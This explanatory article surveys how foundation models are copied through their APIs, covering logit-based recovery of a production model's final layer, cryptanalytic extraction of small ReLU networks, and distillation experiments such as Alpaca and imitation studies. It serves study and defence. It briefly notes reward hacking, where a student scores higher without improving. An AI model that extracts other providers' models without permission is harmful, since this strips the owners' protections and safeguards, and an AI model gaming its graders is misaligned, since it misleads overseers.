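# Copying a foundation model through its outputs and features, and the defences against it

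## What can be copied from a model whose weights are secret

A foundation model is a machine-learning model trained on broad data, usually at great expense, so that people can adapt it to many tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, introduced the term and gave the language models BERT and GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E as examples. A model's weights, a long list of numbers adjusted during training, hold what it has learned. Anyone who has the weights and knows how they fit together into a network can run the model on their own machines, alter it and train it further.

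Some developers publish their models' weights for download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send prompts and receive the model's outputs. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) calls a model "white-box" if users can download it and "black-box" if they can only query it. Some companies offer both kinds. OpenAI, for example, published the weights of its gpt-oss models but offers its flagship GPT models only through an API.

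Even when a model's weights are secret, another developer can send it a large number of prompts, save the answers, and train a new model on the pairs. How much that developer can learn depends partly on which of the model's computations the provider (the company that owns the model and sells access to it) sends back. These can come from several points between the prompt and the reply.

### From prompt to output

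When a customer sends a language model a prompt such as "The capital of France is", software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's LLaMA has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and GPT-4 has about 100,000 (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*). The model converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new vectors from the old ones and mixes in information from other positions in the text. These internal vectors are the model's features.

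The last layer leaves a vector with $h$ entries that the model will use to choose the next token. In the LLaMA family $h$ runs from 4,096 to 8,192, so it is much smaller than the vocabulary. A final matrix $W$, with one row for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary, turns this vector into $l$ scores, the logits. If $g(p)$ is the last feature vector for prompt $p$, then the logits are $z = W g(p)$. An operation named softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

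$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a toy vocabulary has three tokens ("Paris", "Lyon" and "a") with logits of 4, 3 and 1, their probabilities are 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. The natural logarithms of these, the log-probabilities, are −0.35, −1.35 and −3.35. Each is the logit minus 4.35. A full set of log-probabilities therefore preserves every difference between logits and loses only a constant that all the tokens share, so it is nearly as informative as the logits themselves.

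Then the system draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the prompt, and runs the whole computation again for the next token. The text a customer reads is a string of these draws, each of which reveals one token but not the thousands of probabilities the model computed. A customer could estimate the probabilities by repeating the prompt and counting the results, but unlikely tokens take many repetitions. In the toy example, "a" would turn up about once in 29 tries.

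Many recent models also produce a reasoning trace, intermediate text in which the model works on a problem before the final answer. The model samples this text the same way it samples the answer. The only difference is that the provider can remove the trace before sending the reply.

Providers differ in how much of this information they return. Every text service returns the sampled answer, and some also return log-probabilities on request. OpenAI's chat API, for example, can return them for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, though support for settings can vary by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues knew of no production service that returned the full vector of logits.

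Companies mostly hide their models' reasoning traces. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting on the company's API returns the raw trace of a Claude model. A customer can get either a summary written by a separate model or an empty field, which is the default on most recent models. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, written when GPT-5.5 was the recommended model, describes a similar arrangement, with an optional summary and a count of the hidden tokens. So does Google's *Gemini thinking* for the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series. Customers of all three companies pay for the full trace. They can also receive an encrypted copy, which they cannot read but can send back so that the model can continue its earlier reasoning in the next turn. Because gpt-oss is open-weight, whoever runs it can read everything it generates, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to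 pass the raw trace on to users.

Features normally stay on the server too, unless the provider sells them as embeddings. An embedding is a feature vector, typically one for a whole passage or picture. Inputs with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings, so customers use them for search and for sorting documents. A customer who buys embeddings sees part of the model's internal computation, with no sampling in between.

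### Teachers and students

When one model learns from another, the first is the student and the second is the teacher. Distillation is training a student to reproduce what the teacher produces, with or without the permission of the teacher's owner. Extraction is obtaining a model's parameters (also called weights) or its capabilities by querying it without permission. A copier is anyone who trains a student on a teacher without its owner's permission. Security papers use different terms for the teacher and student. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls them the "target model" and the "substitute model", and other papers call the teacher the "victim" or the "oracle".

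Distillation began as a way to run models with less computation. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) aimed to match the quality of an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged, without running every member for every user. It credits Rich Caruana and his collaborators with showing earlier that the knowledge in an ensemble could be compressed into a single small model, and *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) lists other earlier names for the idea, including "model compression" and "mimicking models". Hinton and colleagues suggested that people had been slow to pursue it because they identified a model's knowledge with its parameter values. Their paper instead treats knowledge, more abstractly, as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a network with quite different parameters can also learn.

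Hinton and colleagues' method relies on the probabilities that a teacher gives to wrong answers. An image classifier may give a picture of a BMW a very small probability of being a garbage truck, but a far larger one than of being a carrot. The student can learn something from that ratio about how the teacher generalises, which it couldn't learn from a bare label ("car"). Since the small probabilities are often too close to zero to affect training, they divided all the logits by a number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. At $T = 2$ the toy probabilities above become 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. The student trains at the same temperature to match these "soft targets", and afterwards runs at a temperature of 1.

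In distillation, the teacher model supplies the targets the student trains on, so a copier can begin with a collection of prompts and no correct labels. The method also assumes that the copier can see the teacher's probabilities. A copier who gets only text has to treat each sampled token as the right answer, which provides less information per example.

Work on extraction through paid interfaces began separately, with Tramèr and colleagues in 2016. Cloud services from Amazon, Google, BigML and others had begun to let people upload data, train a model on it and query the model. Google and BigML also let the model's owner charge others for each query. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that this business depends on the model being both confidential and widely accessible. A provider may recover the cost of training from later query fees, but a customer who can copy the model for less than those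 fees has no reason to keep paying. The services also returned confidence values, the classifier's equivalent of a language model's probabilities, which were precise enough to help an attacker work out a simple model's parameters outright.

### Three goals of copying

"Copying a model" can mean reproducing its parameters, its answers, or its skill at some task. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) set out definitions that later work still uses.

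The most demanding goal is to recover exactly the same parameters. Queries alone cannot achieve this for many networks, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, a rectified linear unit (ReLU) is a neuron that passes on positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling all the weights and the bias that feed into it, and halving the weights that carry its output onward, leaves the network's output unchanged. Reordering the neurons within a layer also has no effect on the output. An outsider can therefore hope at best to recover a network that behaves identically to the original. Jagielski and colleagues call this functionally equivalent extraction: the copy $\hat{O}$ satisfies $\hat{O}(x) = O(x)$ for every possible input $x$, where $O$ is the original. When researchers claim exact recovery of parameters, they mean exact up to rescaling and reordering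 of this kind.

A copier may settle for the same answers on the inputs that matter. Fidelity is the probability that student and teacher agree on an input drawn from some chosen distribution:

$$\text{fidelity} = \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\hat{O}(x) \text{ agrees with } O(x)\right]$$

A fidelity figure means little without the distribution $D$ and the test for agreement. Jagielski and colleagues worked with classifiers and counted two models as agreeing when both ranked the same label first. For free text, the evaluator has to decide whether two differently worded replies count as the same answer. Papers also define fidelity differently. Carlini and colleagues reserve the word for agreement on all inputs, which is functional equivalence in the older scheme. The looser definition, agreement over a stated set of inputs, is more useful for language models because nobody can check every prompt.

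Jagielski and colleagues rank matching the teacher's skill as the easiest goal. It is measured by accuracy, the probability that the student gives the correct answer, whereas fidelity measures how often the student agrees with the teacher. The two can differ. Suppose a teacher gets 90 of 100 exam questions right. A student that repeats all 100 of its answers, including the mistakes, has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy. A student that answers every question correctly has 100% accuracy but only 90% fidelity, which makes it a better product than the first student but a worse copy.

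Whether a copier needs accuracy or fidelity depends on the motive, which Jagielski and colleagues divide into theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants the model's value without the cost of developing it and has no use for the teacher's errors, so mostly wants accuracy. In reconnaissance, the attacker uses the copy to attack the original. The attacker can search the copy at leisure for inputs that fool it and then try them on the real service, or use it to infer whether a particular record was in the training data. This requires fidelity, so the copy should reproduce the original's errors too. Foundation models add a complication because they have no single task. A student can match its teacher on school mathematics and fall well short of it in law or in Finnish, so a claim that someone has copied a model's capability holds only for the tasks on which the two were compared.

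### The same method with and without permission

Distillation works the same way whoever owns the original model. Laboratories routinely use it on their own models, training a large model and then training a smaller one on its outputs that is cheaper to serve. Hinton and colleagues, for example, distilled ten speech-recognition models into one, using a slightly outdated version of the architecture behind Android voice search. Google had the original models, the data and the distilled model, so no other owner was involved.

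Between companies, the same steps transfer value from the firm that paid for the teacher to a firm that may sell a competing product. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a 2026 notice about changes to its API, describes the extraction of a model's capabilities to train another model "without authorization", which Anthropic's terms of service prohibit, and alleges that it happens on an industrial scale. Anthropic objects both to losing the capabilities and to the risk that a student acquires them without the safeguards it built against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. The second objection would also apply to a licensed student if its developer left out the safeguards. Whether a given act of distillation counts as extraction depends on contracts and consent, so it cannot be determined from the training code alone.

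### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Mathematical results show what a given type of output reveals about a model's weights. They hold for any model that meets their assumptions, however large or secret it is. They tell us much less about whether a model's skills can be copied, because a student model can become good at a task without sharing any of its teacher's parameters.

Measuring how much skill can be copied requires controlled training experiments, in which researchers train students on different outputs of a teacher (such as answers alone or answers with reasoning) and compare the results. Because the researchers control what varies, they can attribute a difference in results to the output they changed. The findings may not hold beyond the teachers, students and tasks tested, and the models are often smaller than commercial systems. Tests of defences are also experiments,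 but their results depend heavily on how hard the copier is assumed to try. A defence may ruin the data for someone who trains on it naively but do little against an adaptive copier, who suspects a defence and cleans the data or changes the queries to get around it.

Statistical tests of origin check a finished model for traces of a particular teacher. A good test can show that coincidence is a very unlikely explanation for those traces, but it cannot by itself show that the training lacked permission or how much of the student's skill came from the teacher. It must also account for the possibility that the student's developer got the teacher's text second-hand, from the public web.

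Reports from deployed services are the only direct evidence of what copiers do in practice. Most come from providers, who have the account logs but also a commercial interest in the issue, and outsiders can rarely check them. Because providers see the queries sent to their servers but not the copier's training run, a count of suspicious queries does not show what the copier's model gained from them.

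## Mathematical results on what outputs reveal about weights

A model computes its output from an input and its weights, so anyone who chooses the input and sees the output has an equation in which only the weights are unknown. Enough of these equations may determine the weights. This method can recover all the weights of a simple classifier, but researchers have so far used it to recover only the final layer of commercial language models and a few facts about their architecture.

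### Solving for a simple classifier

Logistic regression is a classifier that multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant $\beta$ (the bias), and turns the total into a probability:

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}}$$

Rearranging this gives

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = w\cdot x+\beta$$

The right-hand side is linear in the unknown weights and bias, so each query that returns a confidence value $q$ gives one linear equation. $n+1$ queries are enough to solve for the $n+1$ unknowns, as long as no equation follows from the others. Suppose a classifier with two inputs returns 0.731 for the input (0, 0), 0.953 for (1, 0) and 0.5 for (0, 1). The left-hand sides are 1, 3 and 0, so the bias is 1 and the weights are 2 and −1.

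Tramèr and colleagues tried this on Amazon's prediction service in 2016, using models they had trained in their own accounts instead of a victim's. Copying two logistic regression models took 650 and 1,485 queries, and the longer attack finished in about two and a half minutes. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The longer attack would have cost about 74 cents at the minimum price Google then charged for its own service, $0.50 per 1,000 queries.

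One defence is to return only the label, so that the attacker learns only which side of a boundary an input falls on. This gives the attacker an inequality instead of an equation. Tramèr and colleagues still built copies of several types of model that matched the original on more than 99% of the input space, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

### The final layer of a language model

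A language model's logits are $z = W g(p)$, the final matrix times the last feature vector. The outsider knows neither $W$ nor $g(p)$, so the method for logistic regression doesn't apply directly. But $W$ turns $h$ features into a much larger number of logits, $l$ (4,096 into 32,000 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model). Every logit vector is a weighted sum of the same $h$ columns of $W$, so it lies in an $h$-dimensional subspace of the $l$-dimensional space.

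A toy model with four tokens and two features shows the effect. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and suppose three prompts give the feature vectors (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 4). The logit vectors are (2, 1, 3, 1), (1, 3, 4, −2) and (3, 4, 7, −1). The third is the sum of the first two, because the third feature vector is the sum of the first two. Other prompts would give other combinations, but with only two features no prompt can take the logits in a new direction. Someone who saw only the logits could work out that the model has two features. They could also notice that the third logit is always the sum of the first two and the fourth is always their difference, and so predict half of each new vector from the other half.

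For a real model, the attacker stacks $n$ logit vectors as the columns of a matrix $Q$. Since each column is $W$ times a feature vector, $Q = WH$, where $H$ holds the $n$ unknown feature vectors. The rank of $Q$, meaning its number of linearly independent columns, can't exceed $h$, and it equals $h$ once the prompts are numerous and varied enough (assuming $W$ itself has full rank). Computers round their results, so in practice no column is exactly a combination of the others. The attacker deals with this through a singular value decomposition, which factors the matrix as

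$$Q = U\Sigma V^\top$$

The numbers in $\Sigma$, the singular values, measure how far the data extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. They are large for the directions the model uses and tiny for those that come from rounding, so the number of large values gives $h$.

The same decomposition gives the matrix. If we keep only the $h$ large singular values,

$$U\Sigma = QV = W(HV) = WG$$

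where $G = HV$ is an unknown invertible $h \times h$ matrix. The attacker therefore has $W$ up to multiplication by $G$. In the toy model, doubling the first column of $W$ and halving the first entry of every feature vector leaves all the logits unchanged, so no one could tell the two versions apart from the logits. Carlini and colleagues proved that some ambiguity of this kind always remains for a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, because its earlier layers can absorb the change.

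However, the ambiguity can be smaller than a general $G$. Most language models rescale the last feature vector before multiplying it by $W$, which puts all the feature vectors on a sphere (in the simplest case) and all the logit vectors on an ellipsoid. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) fitted that ellipsoid for a toy model with 64 features and recovered $W$ up to a rotation, with an error near the limit of the computer's precision. The logits hold no information about the remaining rotation.

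Services that return log-probabilities instead of logits reveal almost as much, since the two differ only by a constant for each prompt. In the toy model the constants are about 3.49, 4.35 and 7.07. The third log-probability vector is therefore no longer the sum of the first two, but it differs from that sum by the same amount (0.78) in all four entries. Subtracting each vector's own average removes the constant, and the centred vectors again lie in a space of at most $h$ dimensions. The only additional thing the attacker cannot recover is a shift common to all the rows of $W$, which does not affect the model's probabilities.

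### What researchers recovered from commercial models

In March 2024 two groups independently applied this mathematics to commercial services. Carlini and colleagues first tested the method on six models with public weights. They recovered the width $h$ exactly or within one for five of them, including the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they recovered 757 instead of 768. They inspected its features and found that the model uses only 757 directions at its usual numerical precision.

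They then turned to five OpenAI models, with OpenAI's permission. The services returned log-probabilities for only a few top tokens, but a setting called logit bias let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens. By using both over many calls, the researchers could reconstruct full logit vectors. OpenAI confirmed that all five recovered widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish two of them.

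| OpenAI model | Width recovered | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | unpublished | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | unpublished | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

For ada and babbage, Carlini and colleagues also compared the recovered matrix with the real one, after choosing the $G$ that aligned them best. The typical error per entry was below 0.001, compared with about 0.02 for a randomly initialised matrix in their tests on open models. They skipped this step for the other three models to protect the weights, and deleted the data afterwards.

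Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, studied a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo without such confirmation. They used nearly 6,000 output distributions, at a cost of under $1,000, and found that the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and corrupted outputs would raise the measured width. This inference is reasonable, but the measurement itself gives only the higher figure. They also inferred that the model used around 7 billion parameters per token, since most known transformers of that width do. This guess is weaker, because models of the same width can have different numbers of layers, and some designs have many parameters that they don't use for every token.

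Honest customers could also use the subspace to detect that a provider had changed its model without telling them. Finlayson and colleagues compared successive training checkpoints of one small open model and found that a full output from one checkpoint fitted that checkpoint's subspace and none of the others. This check wouldn't reveal distillation, though, because a student trained separately has its own final matrix.

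OpenAI and Google both changed their services after Carlini and colleagues reported the problem to them. One mitigation the researchers had proposed was to stop customers from using logit bias and log-probabilities in the same request, since having both made the attack about ten times cheaper. This makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it, because the attacker can still infer logits from which token ranks highest. Removing logit bias altogether would have stopped every method known at the time, according to Finlayson and colleagues, but would also have taken away a setting customers used to block unwanted words and control the text.

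Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) write in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that log-probabilities were widely available early on, but many providers now restrict them because of the risk of extraction. Providers could also add noise to the logits, but this may hide less than they would hope. In Khilar's toy model, the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise, but the width remained readable even when the noise was as large as the logits.

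### What one layer is worth

The final matrix $W$ of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA holds 32,000 × 4,096 numbers, or about 131 million, which is roughly 2% of the model. For the 65-billion-parameter version the share is 0.4%. A larger share would not help an attacker much either, because $W$ only converts features into scores for tokens. The earlier layers compute the features $g(p)$ from the prompt. Someone who has recovered only $W$ has no features to feed into it, so unlike someone who steals the full weights, they cannot run the model.

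However, an attacker with a full logit vector and the recovered matrix can solve the equation for $g(p)$, which gives the teacher's last feature vector up to the same unknown $G$. These features are richer data that might help to train a student, as full log-probabilities can. But the attacker can recover them only for prompts already sent to the teacher, and doesn't learn how to compute the features of a new prompt.

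An attacker who has found the subspace also needs far fewer calls to collect each further full output, because about $h$ of its scores determine all $l$, just as two logits determined the other two in the toy model. For a small open model, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that this reduces the number of calls by a factor of 100. They nevertheless judged that a competitor could not use the width to improve its own model. Carlini and colleagues likewise saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the final layer, and no obvious way to continue to the layer beneath. They thought the result mattered because it was the first precise information anyone had extracted from a deployed transformer.

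### Recovering every layer of a small network

For one family of networks, researchers can recover all the layers. These are small, fully connected ReLU networks, in which every neuron receives the outputs of all the neurons in the previous layer and the input is a list of real numbers. With a single hidden layer and one output, such a network computes

$$f(x) = \sum_j a_j \max(0,\; w_j\cdot x + b_j) + c$$

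Each neuron contributes nothing on one side of a boundary and a linear function on the other, so the whole function consists of flat pieces joined at creases. Each crease comes from one neuron switching on or off. When $x$ crosses the boundary of neuron $j$, the slope of $f$ changes by $a_j w_j$. For example, the slope of the one-neuron network $f(x) = \max(0,\, 2x_1 - x_2 - 4)$ changes from (0, 0) to (2, −1) at the crease, which gives the ratio of the two weights. The crease passes through the point (2, 0), which fixes the bias at −4. The outputs don't determine the overall scale, as is true for any ReLU neuron.

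The functions $\max(0, t)$ and $\max(0, -t)$ have the same change in slope at $t = 0$, so an attacker still can't tell from that change on which side of the boundary the neuron is active. An attacker who determines the active side for every neuron in the first layer can compute that layer's outputs for any input, and can then treat the second layer as if it were the first.

In 2019, Smitha Milli and colleagues showed that an attacker who could see the slopes directly could copy a network with one hidden layer almost exactly. Jagielski and colleagues then estimated the slopes from ordinary outputs. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extended the approach to deeper networks and argued that the task resembles recovering the secret key of a cipher. They recovered a network of 100,000 parameters, trained to recognise handwritten digits,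 from about 3 million queries in under an hour. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 0.00000003 on any input.

Their method for finding the signs took time that grew exponentially with the size of the network. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues replaced it with a method whose running time and number of queries grow only polynomially (as a fixed power of the size). They demonstrated it on an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters.

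These attacks all use the network's exact numerical output. In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) gave the first attack that in theory achieves functional equivalence from labels alone. They reported that a network with 100,000 parameters took several hours on a single processor core, but their method needs exponential time in general. At the Eurocrypt conference in 2025, a group including Nicholas Carlini and Adi Shamir presented a label-only attack that they described as running in polynomial time.

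Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, disputed that description. The attack has to observe each neuron switching on or off, but in trained networks some neurons are active for almost every input. The number of queries needed to observe one of them switching can grow exponentially with the network's depth. The attacker can leave out a neuron that is always off, because it contributes nothing, but leaving out one that is almost always active causes errors that carry forward through later layers. Ito and colleagues proposed inferring the missing weights from their effect on the next layer. The resulting copy matches the original only while those neurons stay active, although inputs that switch them off are very hard to find.

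Attackers had also usually needed to know the number of layers and the number of neurons in each. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, removed that requirement for fully connected ReLU networks. They guess a layer's width, starting from one neuron, and attempt the extraction at each guess. If the guess is too large, the weights recovered for the next layer end in a run of zeros, one for each surplus neuron. The largest network in their published results has two hidden layers of 64 neurons and about 55,000 parameters. Recovering its architecture and parameters took 8 to 14 million queries and 44 minutes to two and a half hours, depending on the method. In some runs on three smaller networks, they supplied the correct signs so that errors in recovering them would not affect the outcome, so those runs do not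 test the complete attack.

Deep layers remain hard to recover even with privileged access to the network. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) gave their extraction method access to a network's gradients, internal activations and parameters. In the deepest hidden layer of their largest synthetic network, the method still recovered no neurons when the network used ordinary ReLUs, and 51 to 57 when it used "leaky" ReLUs, which let a small part of a negative input through. They also found that two networks could agree on most predictions while the recovered signs were less accurate, and they warn against treating agreement as evidence that the parameters match.

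### Why the method stops short of a transformer

Carlini and colleagues list several reasons why the ReLU attacks don't carry over to production language models. One is that the attacks must change the input by tiny amounts to measure the output's slope and find where it changes abruptly. A language model's input is a sequence of discrete tokens, which can't be changed this way. The model converts the tokens into vectors that could be, but customers can't supply those vectors.

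Measuring the slopes also requires precise outputs, because the attacker subtracts two outputs that are almost equal. If a service rounds both 1.2345678 and 1.2345690 to 1.23, their difference disappears. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) says that the published polynomial-time attacks typically assume 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits, and that they do not apply to the larger 16-bit image models it studies, whose numbers keep about three. A service that returns only sampled text reveals even less.

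The architecture of transformers is a further difficulty. They contain attention, which mixes information between positions in the text, as well as normalisation and connections that carry a layer's input past the layer to be added to its output. They also mostly use smooth activation functions, which have no creases to look for. Size adds to the difficulty, since a 7-billion-parameter model is nearly 6,000 times as large as the 1.2-million-parameter classifier.

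Some of these obstacles look less permanent than others. At the Crypto conference in 2026, researchers presented attacks on networks with non-linear activations other than ReLU and on convolutional networks, which are often used for images. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) studies a component closer to language models, the gated linear unit (GLU), which multiplies a smooth function of one set of weighted inputs by a second set of weighted inputs. For the common activations SiLU and GELU, the smooth function $s$ satisfies $s(t) - s(-t) = t$. Adding the block's outputs for $x$ and $-x$ therefore eliminates $s$ and leaves a quadratic function of the input, so an attacker can learn from a smooth activation without finding a crease. But the attacker must be able to feed chosen vectors into an isolated block and read its output,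 and a customer of a text service can do neither.

Khilar argues that no technique could fully recover the layers beneath the final one from a model's outputs, because many different layers produce identical outputs. In one toy model with 64 features, the inputs to a layer varied in only 8 directions. Weights that act on the other 56 did not affect the model's outputs, so 1,792 of the 2,048 entries in one of the layer's matrices could not be recovered. Real inputs may be less restricted, so we can infer little about commercial models from this proportion. A copier also does not need weights that never affect the output. The argument rules out recovering all the original weights, but it leaves open whether someone could find different weights that behave the same way.

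Nobody has proved that it is impossible to recover the inner layers of a realistic transformer through queries. Khilar lists such a proof as an open problem, and Zhao and colleagues say that current theory can't quantify the fundamental limits of extraction. Confidence that these layers are safe therefore rests on the failure of known methods, which is weaker support than the proofs behind attacks on the final layer.

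## Experiments that train students on a model's text

A copier who can't recover a teacher model's inner layers can still train a separate student network on the text the teacher produces. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how much of the teacher's skill the student gains, partly because they have trained students on different kinds of text, from chat replies to full reasoning traces.

### What a student learns from one token

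Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the student's output is from its target. At each step a program computes the gradient, which lists how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

Let $t_i$ be the probability the teacher gives to token $i$, and $s_i$ the probability the student gives it. A copier who has only text uses the cross-entropy loss on the token $y$ that the teacher wrote:

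$$L_{\text{text}} = -\ln s_y$$

A developer who also has the teacher's probabilities can use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \sum_i t_i \ln\frac{t_i}{s_i}$$

This is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise.

Suppose the teacher gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The KL divergence is 0.085. The text loss depends on which token the teacher happened to draw: 0.69 for A, 1.20 for B and 1.61 for C. Under the KL loss, training pushes each of the student's logits by an amount proportional to $t_i - s_i$, where $t_i$ and $s_i$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for token $i$. The text loss replaces $t_i$ with 1 for the drawn token and 0 for the others.

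| What the student sees | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, A drawn (70% of the time) | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Text, B drawn (20%) | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| Text, C drawn (10%) | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| The teacher's probabilities | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The average of the three text rows, weighted by how often each token is drawn, exactly equals the bottom row. The two losses therefore lead to the same student in the long run, but training on text is much noisier. In this example, three draws in ten push A's logit down when it should go up. More text averages out the noise, but a copier has to pay for the extra text.

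In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) call the two methods logit-level and sequence-level distillation. Sequence-level distillation is the usual way to copy a closed service, and they describe it as highly effective even though the student doesn't see the model's probabilities.

### Letting the student write and the teacher mark

A student that trains only on the teacher's text never practises continuing its own text, which may contain mistakes the teacher wouldn't make. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, the teacher computes its probabilities at every position, and the student moves towards them. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, use a version with the KL divergence reversed:

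$$L_{\text{reverse}} = \sum_i s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{t_i}$$

Reversing the KL divergence changes which errors are penalised most. A student that gives A a probability of 0.98 and the other two tokens 0.01 each has a KL loss of 0.59 but a reverse KL loss of 0.28. Reverse KL penalises a student less for concentrating on the teacher's most likely token and ignoring reasonable alternatives, and more for writing text to which the teacher assigns low probability.

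A simpler version from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, uses only the token the student sampled and gives it a reward of $\ln t_y - \ln s_y$. In the example, the student would receive 0.34 for writing A and −0.69 for writing C.

Both versions need the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, so they are better suited to a developer who has the teacher's weights than to a copier who buys answers. A copier can more easily ask the teacher for grades. The student writes several answers to a question, the teacher grades them, and reinforcement learning makes the answers with higher grades more likely. A grade is only a few tokens long, so any text interface can supply it.

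*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes this kind of grading with the company's own models. To reward helpfulness, DeepSeek had its earlier model V3 compare each pair of answers four times, with the order of the answers shuffled, and kept only pairs with a clear difference in average score. It then trained a separate reward model on 66,000 pairs to score the answers of the new model, R1.

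The reinforcement learning algorithm compares each answer with others to the same question. If answer $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The good answers then have an advantage of 1.73 and become more likely, while the others have −0.58 and become less likely.

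A student trained on a model's grades can learn to score higher without improving, a problem called reward hacking that training on text doesn't have. DeepSeek saw signs of it when training for longer against the preference model, so it used that model's rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

### The dispute over style and ability

In March 2023 a group at Stanford University released Alpaca, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The group had an OpenAI model write instructions and answers, then trained LLaMA on the pairs with the standard next-token loss. Several groups followed with similar projects, and many claimed that their models nearly matched their teachers. One group claimed that its model, Vicuna, had 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Some people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage.

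Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested that conclusion. They trained GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. For broad imitation, they gathered ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online, which avoided querying OpenAI's service. For narrow imitation, they had ChatGPT write 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions about Wikipedia topics.

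About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But broad imitation did not improve the students on any of the knowledge and coding benchmarks, and more data sometimes made them worse. The 13-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions fell from 20 to 15 after broad imitation, while ChatGPT scored 31.

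The students learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA without training on ChatGPT's text also gave a list 13% of the time, and the student trained on the most data did so 81% of the time. A second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt was also a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, a student answered a technical question with a neat list of differences between two algorithms, but every difference it listed was wrong. A crowd worker without the relevant expertise could easily prefer such an answer.

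Narrow imitation worked much better, raising the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 27. Some of that gain may come from familiarity with short factual answers, because the researchers modelled their 6,000 training pairs on examples from the benchmark's validation set. They attributed the drop after broad imitation partly to the mismatch between conversational training data and the short answers the tests required. The benchmark scores therefore reflected style as well as knowledge, though they were less misleading than the crowd workers' judgements.

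Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its ability from pre-training, the long first stage of training on a very large body of text, and that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) mainly teaches it to use the abilities it already has. Their title is more sweeping than this finding. They wrote that imitation is weak when the student's base model is far behind the teacher, and that a group with an equally good base model could easily mimic the teacher's behaviour. They also noted that they had not tried using the teacher as a grader.

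### What visible reasoning changed

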